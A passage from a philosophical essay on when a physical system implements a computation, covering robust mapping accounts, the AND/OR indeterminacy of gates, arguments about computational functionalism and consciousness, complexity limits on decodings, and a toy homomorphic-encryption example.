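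Brown also doubts that CSAs describe algorithms well. Each component's next value may depend on the whole list, so a CSA can do any computation in a single step. For example, if some components hold the digits of two numbers, a rule can put the digits of their product into other components without using any method of multiplication.

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes a related objection about Turing machines, which have a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Chalmers translates a Turing machine into a CSA by listing the state of the head and of every square on the tape. Sprevak replies that the list no longer distinguishes the head, which controls the process, from the tape, which holds the data. It also omits that the head must pass over the squares in between to reach a distant one. Chalmers could add these features to the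 formalism, but Sprevak argues that other kinds of computer would need different and incompatible additions. If he is right, a physical system could meet the conditions for the translated CSA without working as a Turing machine does, so the match would not establish which method the system uses.

### The robust mapping account

In *The Physical Signature of Computation*, published in 2024, Anderson and Piccinini restrict the mapping by means of information. Their robust mapping account has three conditions:

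1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some physical state of a part of the system maps onto it.
2. The transitions between physical states map onto the transitions between the corresponding computational states.
3. Each physical state that maps onto a computational state carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as that computational state does.

The last condition, called physical-computational equivalence (PCE), excludes the warming rock. Someone who knows only that the two-state automaton is in state 0 can predict that 1 comes next, but cannot tell whether this is the first 0 or the second. Someone who knows that the rock is at T+2 can tell that it is the second. If all four steps of the run are equally likely, the temperature carries two bits of information about the position in the run, and the symbol carries only one. The hotplate doesn't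 change this, because the temperature of a reliably warming rock indicates the position just as well.

A real NOT gate with its output wired back may output one 0 at 0.1 volts and the next at 0.2 volts, but normally no one can tell from these small differences how long the gate has been running. Here PCE has to apply to the voltage, not to the gate's complete physical condition. If Putnam is right that complete physical conditions never recur, then they always contain more information than the computational state, in computers and rocks alike.

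Systems with a clock and a dial also fail PCE. In the table for Chalmers's construction, the states [1, 1] and [4, 1] both count as A, but the clock shows which one the system is in. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini answer an argument based on Chalmers's in this way, saying that the construction satisfies the conditions on states and transitions but violates PCE. The pair of clocks that mimics the two-bit counter should fail too, if PCE applies to each bit separately. The first and second positions of the left clock both count as x = 0, but x stays at 0 after the first and goes to 1 after the second. An observer can see this without putting the clocks out of step.

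PCE also sets a stricter standard for what computes at all. Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements some computation, even if only a single-state automaton, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the counterfactual, causal and dispositional accounts share this consequence. Anderson and Piccinini deny that every physical system computes. They call a description of a system weak if it satisfies the conditions on states and transitions, and robust if it also satisfies PCE. A strong description also requires that an agent could use the system to carry out the computation.

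### Objections to the robust mapping account

Most of the criticism concerns how the account relates to Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account, on which a computing system is a mechanism that has the function of computing. In *It takes two to make a view go right*, Williams (2024) observes that the book uses robust mappings to explain computation in artefacts but returns to mechanisms to explain it in brains. Williams doubts that the two fit together, because a mechanistic description is abstract in that it leaves out details of the system, and leaving out more details never turns it into a formal object such as an automaton.

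Anderson and Piccinini disagree in a reply on The Brains Blog. They argue that leaving out a system's materials and components does yield a computational description if what remains fits the mathematical definition of an automaton. They regard the robust mapping and mechanistic accounts as complementary. A robust mapping establishes that the system implements a computation, and the mechanistic account adds that performing this computation is the system's function. The worn brass wheel could then robustly implement a different automaton and still be a faulty counter.

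Marcin Miłkowski, also on The Brains Blog, doubts that someone could get round PCE by declaring the awkward physical states irrelevant, because doing so could upset the match in information. He worries more about usability, since a mechanism too large for any agent to manage would fail that test. Anderson and Piccinini accept this but reply that only strong descriptions require usability, so the huge mechanism could still implement the computation. Miłkowski also wonders why the book keeps the mechanistic account. Anderson and Piccinini answer that their first condition, on physical states for each value of each variable, is essentially mechanistic.

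Kersten calls the book a triumph in a 2026 review but asks whether it makes the mechanistic account obsolete. The reply to Williams largely answers this, because a robust mapping does not establish what a system is for. Kersten also finds little in the book about how cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use computational models. Curtis-Trudel goes further in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, a commentary on The Brains Blog, and doubts that distinguishing systems that compute from those that do not adds much to our understanding of computation in science. This objection applies to only one use of the account. Someone who already knows that a chip computes still needs a test that excludes false mappings to find out what it computes.

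### What an observer would have to measure

On the simple mapping account, a recording of one run and any decoding that fits it are enough evidence. To establish the counterfactual condition, an observer has to see the same state followed by the right successor in different circumstances, for example by measuring the rock at T in the morning, in the evening and in the shade. If the weather varies enough, the observer may only have to wait, but waiting does not help with states the system never enters by itself.

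Waiting does not establish causes either, because even if T+1 followed T every time, the sun could be responsible for both. The observer has to change the rock's temperature without changing the sun, perhaps by pouring water over the rock, and see whether its later states change as the mapping requires. To establish a disposition, the observer can remove outside influences and see what the system does. Knowing how the system is built may also be enough, just as a chemist can know that a grain of salt is soluble without dissolving it.

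For a CSA, the observer must also find the parts and set them separately. The two-bit counter needs four trials. A 64-bit register has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and testing them all at a billion trials a second would take more than 580 years. Chalmers allows a shorter method when each component depends on only a few others, because the conditionals then need to include only those. If every bit depends on three bits, 64 × 2³ = 512 trials cover all the rules. The observer needs other evidence, such as a circuit diagram, that nothing else affects each bit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) points out that investigators of artificial systems often have almost unlimited freedom to observe and experiment. This makes such systems well suited to causal abstraction, which formally compares interventions on a system with interventions on a simpler model.

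PCE calls for less interference and more precise measurement. The observer records the physical states in finer detail than the decoding needs, then checks whether the extra detail predicts anything further about the run. Measuring the rock's temperature for one morning is enough to show that it fails. Showing that a system passes is harder, because a better instrument might still find detail that predicts more, and the observer has to know which physical quantity carries the computation. In a chip, the observer has to measure the voltages of individual memory cells. A probe on the supply cable measures only the total current, so it cannot show which part of the chip holds which value.

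## One device, several computations: whether the answer depends on the observer

The tests in the previous section exclude the rock, but some devices pass them under more than one description. A simple case is an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire, each carrying 0 or 5 volts. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes such a gate by its voltages, as in the first three columns here. The other columns translate each row into symbols in two ways.

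| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If 5 volts means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both readings satisfy Chalmers's conditions, because the wires are separate parts, every row holds reliably, and an engineer can set the inputs and check. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation.

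This problem is much weaker than Putnam's. Even someone who labels each wire separately has only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options, which give eight different functions. All eight have either a single 1 or a single 0 among their four outputs, so none of them is XOR, which has two of each. If the observer uses one convention throughout, some devices compute the same function under either convention. For example, a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 whichever voltage means 1. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that more complex systems allow fewer consistent readings, but insist that the function a system computes always depends partly on the mapping.

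### A gate with three levels

Shagrir described a different kind of case in 2001, using a device with more than two voltage levels. Suppose a gate distinguishes low, middle and high voltages. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and middle otherwise.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Middle | Middle |
| **Middle** | Middle | Middle | Middle |
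| **High** | Middle | Middle | High |

This time everyone agrees that 1 stands for the higher voltages, but they still have to decide whether the middle level counts as 1. If only the high level does, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the gate computes AND. If the middle level does too, the output is 1 unless both inputs are low, and the gate computes OR. Someone could also keep all three levels separate and read the device as a gate with three symbols.

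The device's behavior does rule out one grouping, in which low and high both count as 1 and middle counts as 0. Two low inputs then give 1, while a low and a high input give 0. The input symbols are 1 and 1 in both cases, so no table of symbols can describe the device under this grouping.

*On two different kinds of computational indeterminacy* argues that writers often conflate these cases. The three-level gate raises the question of how to group physical states, while the two-level gate has clear groups and raises the question of how to interpret them. Anderson and Piccinini hold that their robust mapping account makes computation determinate. It might exclude the coarser groupings of the three levels, but it does not seem to settle how to interpret the two-level gate, because 5 volts carries the same information whether it means 1 or 0.

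### The multiple-computations theorem

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, trace the problem to statistical mechanics, the part of physics that connects the exact states of particles with large-scale properties such as temperature. A system's microstate is its exact condition, like Putnam's maximal state. Physicists group microstates that share some property into a macrostate. An instrument that measures voltage sorts the microstates differently from one that measures position. There are infinitely many ways to sort them, and Hemmo and Shenker argue that the resulting macrostates are all equally real.

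On their analysis, a computation consists of dynamics, the physical laws that take the system from one microstate to the next, and a value assignment, which selects some macrostates and labels them 0 or 1. Because the dynamics do not determine the assignment, a single physical process carries out many computations at once. In an example they adapt from Putnam, a system passes through eight states, S0 to S7. If the even-numbered states count as 1 and the rest as 0, it produces 10101010. If the first four count as 1 instead, it produces 11110000.

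This example is less persuasive than the gate. In the first sequence, 1 always leads to 0 and 0 always leads to 1. In the second, 1 is followed three times by 1 and then by 0, so the symbol does not determine what comes next, and no automaton with only those two states could have produced the sequence. The example works because Hemmo and Shenker adopt the simple mapping account as a working hypothesis. They regard as uncontroversial only the more modest theorem that some systems complex enough to compute implement more than one computation at a time, even on stricter accounts. They support this theorem with cases from other writers, including Shagrir and Sprevak. The physics therefore shows that there are many groupings, and examples like the three-level gate show that more than one can pass a strict test.

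Even the modest theorem raises again Shagrir's worry that one brain would have many minds, which Hemmo and Shenker call the many-minds problem. Each mind would belong to the whole brain, not to a part of it. A related question is why people looking at a laptop see a word processor and none of the other computations. Hemmo and Shenker answer that people are physical systems too, and their senses respond to only some macrostates. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, similarly argues that a computer's work seems objective only because people tie their conventions to the user interface.

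Hemmo and Shenker argue that using a computer's surroundings to pick out one computation as the real one starts a regress. A screen wired to the computer is another physical system with many groupings of its own, and so is whatever reads the screen. They conclude that physics can single out a computation only if kinds of mental state are identical with kinds of physical state, which means giving up the idea that the same mind could run on different materials.

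### Content, function and use

Other philosophers think that what a device computes can depend on more than what it implements. In *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, Shagrir (2020) points out that one system can implement several automata at the same place and time, and even in the same physical properties. He concludes that what the system's states represent helps determine which computation it performs. His *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) develops this into an account with three requirements: the system implements some formalism, its physical quantities represent things in a target domain, and its inputs and outputs mirror relations in that domain.

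Suppose the two-level gate controls a bank vault. Each input goes to 5 volts when one of two managers turns a key, and 5 volts at the output opens the door. The door opens only if both managers turn their keys, so the gate computes AND. An identical gate controls the burglar alarm. Each input is at 5 volts when a window is closed and at 0 when it is open, and 0 volts at the output sounds the siren. The siren sounds if at least one window is open, so this gate computes OR.

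However, the second gate also signals that all is well when both windows are closed, which is AND again. The question of which function it computes has a single answer only if the wires in fact represent open windows rather than closed ones. The siren makes that reading natural, but the wiring is the same on either reading.

Frances Egan thinks content is unnecessary here. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she accepts that people can interpret a device as either an AND gate or an OR gate, but argues that nothing is indeterminate once they specify how it responds to different voltages. On her view, content is then only a "gloss" on the computation. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, maintains that specific content determines which mathematical function the system computes. They seem to be asking for different things, because Egan's description gives a table of input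 and output voltages, while Shagrir wants to know whether that table is a way of computing AND or OR.

Piccinini's mechanistic account, which appeals to what a device is for, also avoids content. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, a discussion of his 2015 book, he defines computing as the manipulation of "medium-independent" vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is a physical variable or one of its values, such as a voltage. It is medium-independent if the rule depends only on certain differences between vehicles and ignores their other physical properties, so other materials could do the same job. Piccinini wants it to be a matter of fact which computation a system performs, and he objects that the content of digital computers depends on observers. He accepts that facts outside a device may help determine what it computes but denies that they must be facts about meaning. Shagrir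 replies in his book that scientists can discover computational properties even if those properties are not objective in such a strong sense.

Ma and Kanai explain that, for Piccinini, the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but how the mechanism processes physical states determines which states count as the same digit. The gates in the vault and the alarm process voltages in the same way, so they perform the same definite computation, although it is neither AND nor OR.

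The account handles the three-level gate better. Suppose the output controls a robot arm that moves only when the voltage is high. The arm stays still at both the low and middle levels, so they count as one digit, and if movement means 1, the gate computes AND. If the arm also moved at the middle level, the gate would compute OR. The surrounding machinery determines how the voltage levels are grouped into digits, without representing anything.

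Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, doubts that this approach can identify computation in nature. A mechanism can follow a rule about voltages between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, but a rule about 1s and 0s needs a further mapping from voltages to digits. Designers provide that mapping for a chip, but nobody does for a neuron. Maley points out that Piccinini's definition of a rule also covers a lawn sprinkler, which turns water pressure and nozzle position into a jet. Medium-independence must therefore exclude the sprinkler, but Maley argues that it either includes too many systems or includes brains only if we already assume that they compute.

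The remaining proposal, like Wiggershaus's, makes the answer depend on the user. Ma and Kanai describe a 2014 proposal by Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon, who define computing as using a physical system to model an abstract one. The user encodes a problem in physical states, lets the system run and decodes the result. If the user of the two-level gate takes 5 volts as 1 at both ends, the gate computes AND. If they take 5 volts as 1 at the inputs and 0 volts as 1 at the output, it computes the opposite, NAND. Two people with different conventions could use it for both at once. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of a chess program, which someone could use to move pieces against an opponent or, by mapping the squares of the board onto coloured lamps, as part of an art installation. Bishop and Nasuto think there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from such uses.

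Each account requires an outside observer to look for different evidence. An observer with a voltmeter and control of the inputs can easily get the table in volts, since four trials are enough for the two-level gate. To find out which voltage differences matter to a robot arm, the observer also needs access to the arm. The gate's purpose may appear in design documents. The observer may be able to infer the gate's content by following the wires to the windows, but this would not work for a number that stands for a bank balance, because agreements between people link it to money.

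The user's convention may exist only in a notebook or in someone's memory. If the user reverses it, the gate's voltages and current draw stay the same.

### The argument against computational functionalism

Searle and others have used the observer's role to argue that computation cannot explain consciousness. Searle's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols.
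2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone, but only because someone treats it as one.
3. Whether a creature is conscious does not depend on how anyone treats it.
4. Therefore, running a computation cannot be enough to make something conscious.

Searle's better-known Chinese room argument, from 1980, differs in granting that the symbols exist. A person in the room follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives sensible answers without understanding them. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. As Bishop and Nasuto stress, he did not deny that machines could think, but he thought they would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

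Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper from March by a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more elaborate argument:

1. Implementation requires a mapping from physical states to abstract states.
2. The abstract states are concepts, and a concept such as red exists only in an agent who has drawn it from experience.
3. Physical systems can settle into stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts, but only an agent can assign those states to a finite set of symbols.
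4. The mapping therefore needs an experiencing agent, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker.
5. Since there is no computation without consciousness, computation cannot be what produces consciousness.

Lerchner supports the third step with a device that passes through a series of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices. But the series is only a trace, and defenders of causal accounts accept that a trace fits many computations. The AND/OR gate is a better example for Lerchner, because it remains ambiguous even when the gate's whole input-output table is known.

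He also argues that a gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch the same way if the symbols referred to nothing. Pain, in contrast, must have physical effects to make someone say they are in pain. A functionalist can accept that the meanings of symbols have no effects and reply that the states themselves do.

Functionalists can also reject the second step. The letters A, B and C in the counter's table only mark positions in a pattern of transitions, and are not concepts that anyone drew from experience. The last step is doubtful too, because a description can require a mind even if the thing it describes does not. Hearts pumped blood before there were people to classify them as pumps.

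Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against the mechanistic version of this reply. Two physically different systems that perform the same computation belong to the same abstract type, and Bishop and Nasuto argue that someone has to decide which systems belong to that type. Evolution does not remove the need for that decision, because it selects mechanisms that help an organism survive and does not select one computational description of them.

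Lerchner concludes that artificial intelligence will not become conscious by running more powerful algorithms. Campero and colleagues separate objections to computational functionalism from objections to consciousness in digital machines, and Lerchner's argument is mainly of the first kind. If it succeeds, running a program cannot make a chip conscious, though the chip's physical constitution might still do so. Lerchner allows that some artificial system might have the right constitution, but sees no reason to think a silicon chip does.

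### What stays the same when the labels change

The main reply to Searle and Lerchner is that changing the labels does not change what causes what. If someone holds one input of the two-level gate at 0 volts, the output stays at 0 volts whatever happens to the other input. This is true whether the gate is read as AND or as OR. A functionalist can therefore say that minds depend on the causal organisation that all the labellings share.

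Ma and Kanai develop this reply into a position they call intrinsic computational functionalism. It holds that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on computational structure that the system has independently of anyone's interpretation. They propose two necessary conditions. First, a relevant property must survive any renaming of the system's variables that leaves its dynamics unchanged. "Gives one of its two voltages only when both inputs have it" meets this condition, but "computes AND" does not. Second, the variables must affect one another, and their organisation must show in how the system responds to interventions. The gate appears to fail this condition because its output has no effect on its inputs. Meeting both conditions is not enough for consciousness. Ma and Kanai say that a small network that settles into stored patterns meets both, but they do not consider it a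 plausible candidate.

They argue against Lerchner by distinguishing three choices an observer makes. The first is how to label the states, which they agree is arbitrary. The second is where to draw the system's boundary, which variables to track and which interventions to consider. The third is the level of detail, which they think the system's own dynamics can determine once the observer has made the second choice. Unlike the labelling, the second and third choices can be wrong, because they imply effects that interventions may not produce. In the three-level gate, for example, if low and high count as the same symbol, then changing one of two low inputs to high should leave the output symbol the same, but the symbol changes.

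The groupings that give AND and OR both pass this test. Ma and Kanai suggest several ways to choose a level of detail, including a measure called effective information, which is the number of bits that an effect carries about which intervention caused it when all interventions are equally likely. With three symbols, the gate has nine input pairs. One gives low, one gives high and seven give middle, so the effective information is about 0.99 bits. With either grouping into two symbols, the gate has four input pairs. Three give one output and one gives the other, so the effective information is about 0.81 bits. The three-symbol reading therefore ranks higher by this measure than both AND and OR. Other measures may favour a different level, and Ma and Kanai accept that the choice of measure depends on one's theory of consciousness.

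Their second paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, adds that the states in a mapping must be the system's own. Each must be a group of physical states that makes a causal difference, and the current group, together with any input or intervention, must determine the next group. This excludes grouping low with high, but again both AND and OR appear to pass. The paper does not assume that only one level of detail counts. It allows that a system could support consciousness at several levels at once, and to that extent it leaves the many-minds problem unsolved.

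The paper's central theorem is that if consciousness depends only on this intrinsic structure, a simulation with the same structure as a brain has the same conscious properties. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the proof is short because the premise already excludes every other factor. They present the theorem as a way to clarify that a critic has to show the simulation lacks some particular structure that consciousness needs.

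Each side relies on an assumption that the other rejects. Lerchner must assume that identifying a state by what it does under intervention is just another way of assigning it a symbol. Ma and Kanai must assume that consciousness depends on a pattern of causes and effects that different materials could share, which they describe as a commitment they have not demonstrated. They also need a defensible choice of variables and boundaries, and they do not claim that the system alone can provide one. Lerchner points out that a computer can simulate photosynthesis without making any glucose. Ma and Kanai reply that glucose requires a particular chemistry, but consciousness may or may not require one.

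Some of the disagreement is about words. Ma and Kanai accept that people who use "computation" only for symbols that someone interprets may not count their view as computational functionalism. Someone who uses the word that way could agree with Lerchner that computation is not enough for consciousness and still believe that a machine with the right causal organisation would be conscious.

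## When the decoding does the computing: costly mappings and encrypted computation

Anyone who reads the paper tape that allowed a three-notch wheel to run the six-state counter has to do all the counting themselves. Several writers have therefore proposed that a mapping from physical states to computational states counts only if using it takes much less work than doing the computation without the system.

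### A waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies this idea to a triviality argument about a waterfall. The laws of physics take each initial state of the water to a final state, and if the laws are reversible, no two initial states lead to the same final state. Suppose initial states s1 to s4 lead to t1 to t4, and someone wants the waterfall to compute the function that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1, 3 into 4 and 4 into 2. They can label the initial states 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the final states 3, 1, 4 and 2, and under these labels the waterfall computes the function. With enough states, the numbers could stand for chess positions and moves.

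Aaronson asks how anyone would use the waterfall to play chess. They would need to reduce the chess problem to the waterfall problem, with one efficient procedure for turning any chess position into an initial state of the water and another for reading a good move from the final state. But the labels on the final states are just a list of good moves, so whoever writes them must already know how to play. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and needs similar time and memory. If he is right, waterfalls have nothing to do with chess, however anyone interprets them.

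Requiring the translation to be efficient is not enough, because an efficient translator may be able to solve the problem without using the waterfall. Complexity theorists met this difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. If the translator may also use polynomial time, every such problem can be translated into every other. One remedy is to limit the translator's working memory to about the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is informative only if a translator too weak to solve either problem can show the equivalence.

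Someone could still hide the moves in how they write down the water's states. Aaronson replies that every computational problem presupposes a reasonable way of writing inputs and outputs. Factoring a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors, but that doesn't count as solving the factoring problem.

The limit excludes the wheel with the tape, because reading the tape takes longer with every key press, while reading the state of a real six-notch wheel takes one glance however many keys someone has pressed. The limit still allows some mappings that look trivial. A clock can stand in for the three-state counter on a run of 1s, and an observer can find the state at tick 1,000,000 by dividing by three and taking the remainder. If the clock stands in for an automaton that does a long search, the observer may have to carry out the search to label the ticks.

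Small devices are harder to judge because complexity theory is mostly about how the resources a computation needs grow with the size of its input. Aaronson acknowledges that perfect chess on an ordinary board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, a constant that does not count as growth, but he answers that growth rates are usually a good guide in practice. They are little help with the gate that computes AND or OR, because both readings take equally little computation.

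### Running time and program length

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give the decoding a formal definition. A physical system has a set of states X and a law *f* that takes the state at time *t* to the state at a later time *t*′. An abstract machine has states Y and a rule *g* that does the same. An encoding φ assigns to each abstract state *y* a set φ(*y*) of physical states, and these sets do not overlap. The system emulates the machine if, for every *y* and every pair of times,

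*f*(*t*, *t*′, φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*)).

If the system starts in any physical state that stands for *y*, it ends in one that stands for the state the machine would reach from *y*. The decoding, φ⁻¹, goes from physical states back to abstract ones. For the brass counter, φ(B) contains all angles near 120 degrees.

Wolpert and Korbel are mainly interested in systems such as brains, insect colonies and turbulent flows, for which no designer has supplied a decoding. Many of these systems emulate infinitely many machines. People who ask what such a system computes usually assume tacitly that the encoding and decoding maps do none of the real computing. In the most extreme violation of this assumption, the encoding puts the finished answer into the initial state and the system only has to preserve it. Wolpert and Korbel suggest requiring both maps to run in polynomial time, which also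 ensures that a user can load the problem and read the result reasonably quickly.

By Aaronson's reasoning, this bound is too loose for easy computations, since a polynomial-time decoder could perform the entire computation of either brass counter. Wolpert and Korbel worry that the bound is too strict for hard computations, and describe a looser version in which the maps may be about as powerful as the machine itself. But a decoder that powerful could also perform the machine's computation. Researchers who match neural networks to simpler models must also decide how powerful a mapping to allow.

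*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) proposes limiting the length of the mapping instead. It treats an interpretation as a pair of functions, one from physical states to machine states and the other from inputs to interventions on the physical system. Counterfactuals about the machine must have true counterparts in the system. Millhouse then ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies each one.

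Judging a mapping by its running time can give a different result from judging it by its length. Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that under Putnam's method a list of whole numbers would count as running any program, with the number N standing for step N. Manheim objects that someone has to run the program elsewhere to find out what each number stands for. That can take a very long time, but the instructions need only include the program and say to run it for N steps. If the program is short but runs for a long time, such as one that prints the digits of π, a limit on length alone would hardly count against the list. Millhouse's ranking might still put this reading below the simpler one on which the list only counts.

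Manheim also argues that a mapping for every possible program would require knowing which programs eventually stop, which Turing proved no program can determine in every case. This part of the argument is weaker, because we can find a program's state at step 1,000 by running it for 1,000 steps, whether or not it ever stops.

According to Jessica Taylor's post *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025), Jeff Buechner has also proposed a limit of this general kind, allowing only computationally realistic interpretations. This rules out, for example, interpreting a rock as solving the halting problem.

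### The objection that a brain needs no decoder

A commenter on Manheim's post objects that it doesn't matter how much computation a mapping takes. If functionalism is true, people were conscious long before anyone tried to match neurons to computational states. The mapping does nothing to a bag of popcorn (Mike Johnson's replacement for Putnam's rock), and it need not even exist. So if a brain can have a mind without a mapping, popcorn should be able to as well.

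Manheim replies that a static mapping cannot compute anything, and that the computation took place when someone made the mapping by working out which popcorn state matched which mental state. A brain, by contrast, has circuitry that does the computing itself. This answers people who have made a mapping, but the commenter's point was that nobody has to make one.

A better reply is that the limit applies to whichever mapping takes the least computation, whether or not anyone has written it down. The brain may have a mapping that takes little computation while the popcorn has none, just as a number can have a small factor that nobody has found. A functionalist would still need to explain why the amount of computation a mapping takes should affect whether a system has a mind. One explanation is that if every possible decoder has to do the whole computation, the physical system is probably not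 doing it.

Another commenter proposes measuring how much help a system gives. For a brain and a sandstorm, the measure would be the length of the shortest program that prints a record of the brain's activity when given a record of the sandstorm, divided by the length of the shortest program that prints the brain's record without it. A ratio near 0 would suggest that the sandstorm reproduces what the brain does, and a ratio near 1, which the commenter expects, would suggest that it contributes nothing. A third commenter thinks Manheim has ruled out some interpretations without solving the general problem of which one is correct, and Manheim concedes that "refuting" may be too strong a word.

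### A cipher that fits every message

Encryption tests these limits because it is designed to make a decoding hard to find. The simplest example is the one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding bit of the message, and the receiver flips the same bits back.

Suppose the encrypted message, or ciphertext, is 1011. With the key 0110 it decodes to 1101, the input that the brass counter received. With the key 1011 it decodes to 0000. Each of the 16 possible messages matches exactly one of the 16 possible keys. An eavesdropper who has only the ciphertext therefore learns only the length of the message, however powerful their computer.

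Anyone can therefore choose a message and then calculate a key that produces it, much as Putnam chose an automaton and then grouped the rock's states to match. Stoica treats a cipher of this kind as one more reinterpretation of the same bits. A limit on running time does not exclude the contrived key, since decoding takes only one operation per bit. A limit on length works better, because the key is as long as the message and supplies everything the ciphertext lacks. Counting the work of making the key also helps, since nobody can calculate a key that produces 1101 without already having 1101, whereas a genuine receiver has the key before the message arrives.

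### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting them. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009, after cryptographers had looked for one for three decades. As Stoica describes it, a user sends a server encrypted data and an evaluation key, which lets the server process the data without reading them. The server returns an encrypted result, and the user decrypts it with a secret key.

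A toy scheme with whole numbers illustrates how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the user adds a small even number, called noise, and a multiple of 101. For example, 0 can become 0 + 6 + 707 = 713, and 1 can become 1 + 4 + 505 = 510. To decrypt a number, the user divides it by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd. The remainders are 6 for 713 and 5 for 510, so the decrypted bits are 0 and 1.

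Adding the two encrypted numbers gives 1,223, which has remainder 11 and so decodes to 1, the value of 0 XOR 1. Multiplying them gives 363,630, which has remainder 30 and so decodes to 0, the value of 0 AND 1. XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build any logic circuit, so a server can in principle run any program for a fixed number of steps by adding and multiplying encrypted numbers.

The two-bit counter needs only addition, because both its rules can be written with XOR (flipping y is the same as y XOR 1). At every step, the server adds the stored y to the stored x, and adds 510, an encrypted 1, to the stored y.

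| Step | Stored x | Stored y | Remainders | Decoded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406 | 713 | 2, 6 | 00 |
| 1 | 1,119 | 1,223 | 8, 11 | 01 |
| 2 | 2,342 | 1,733 | 19, 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 4,075 | 2,243 | 35, 21 | 11 |
| 4 | 6,318 | 2,753 | 56, 26 | 00 |

The remainders grow because the noise adds up. By step 6 the noise in x exceeds 101, and x decodes wrongly. Gentry solved this by having the server run the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext for the same bit with less noise.

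The toy scheme is easy to break, but real schemes use much larger keys. Each bit also has many possible ciphertexts, which matters for security. Aaronson mentions in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* a 2002 result that a quantum computer could break any fully homomorphic scheme that always encrypts the same data identically. That result does not apply to Gentry's scheme, which uses randomness. Nobody has proved that such schemes are secure, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

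### Whether the encrypted machine runs the counter

On Chalmers's account, the server in the example implements the two-bit counter. It has separate places for x and y, and as long as the noise stays small, every row of the counter's table holds reliably, whichever ciphertexts are stored. The mapping groups numbers by whether their remainder when divided by 101 is odd. The key is part of this mapping and need not exist physically, so the server would still implement the counter if every copy of the key were deleted.

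Anderson and Piccinini's condition on information is harder to apply. The stored values 406 and 6,318 both stand for x = 0, but someone with a list of the stored numbers can tell the two 0s apart. The server would fail if the condition applied to the stored numbers, but it might pass if the condition applied only to whether the remainders are odd, much as the condition applies only to the voltage of a NOT gate.

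With the key, the server also meets the limit on decoding effort. Decoding takes one division per bit, however long the program has run, so a user can save work by sending the server a hard problem, which was not possible with the waterfall. The key is also short compared with the data it decodes, unlike a one-time pad. In Wolpert and Korbel's terms, φ(*y*) contains all the ciphertexts of *y*, and encrypting means picking one of them. They note that computer scientists study how hard it is to invert such a mapping in work on one-way functions and cryptography.

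Whether the server still runs the counter without the key depends on what we require of the decoding program. If a short, fast program only has to exist mathematically, losing the key changes nothing, because the program with 101 written into it is still short and fast. If someone has to be able to find such a program with reasonable effort, the server would stop running the counter when the last copy of the key disappeared, although nothing in the server had changed. The first requirement is therefore a better test of which computation the server runs, and the second is a better test of what an observer can find out.

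### What an observer without the key can learn

Someone who can inspect the whole server without having the key can see which numbers it adds and where it stores the results, and can work out that x becomes x XOR y. But they cannot tell whether y flips at every step unless they know that 510 stands for 1.

How much of the program an observer can see depends on how the user sets up the computation. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a discussion-list post from 2017, Jason Resch imagines a brain simulation written as a circuit of additions and multiplications that act on an encrypted brain state. An observer can see everything about the circuit except the state it acts on. The user could instead encrypt both the program and the state, and have the server run a general-purpose interpreter. The observer would then learn little more than the size of the computation and the number of steps.

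The observer can also intervene if they have the public key, which many schemes provide so that anyone can encrypt. Adding an encrypted 1 to the stored y flips the bit, and at the next step the stored x differs from what it would have been. The observer can find out which parts of the machine affect which others, but not whether they have changed a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

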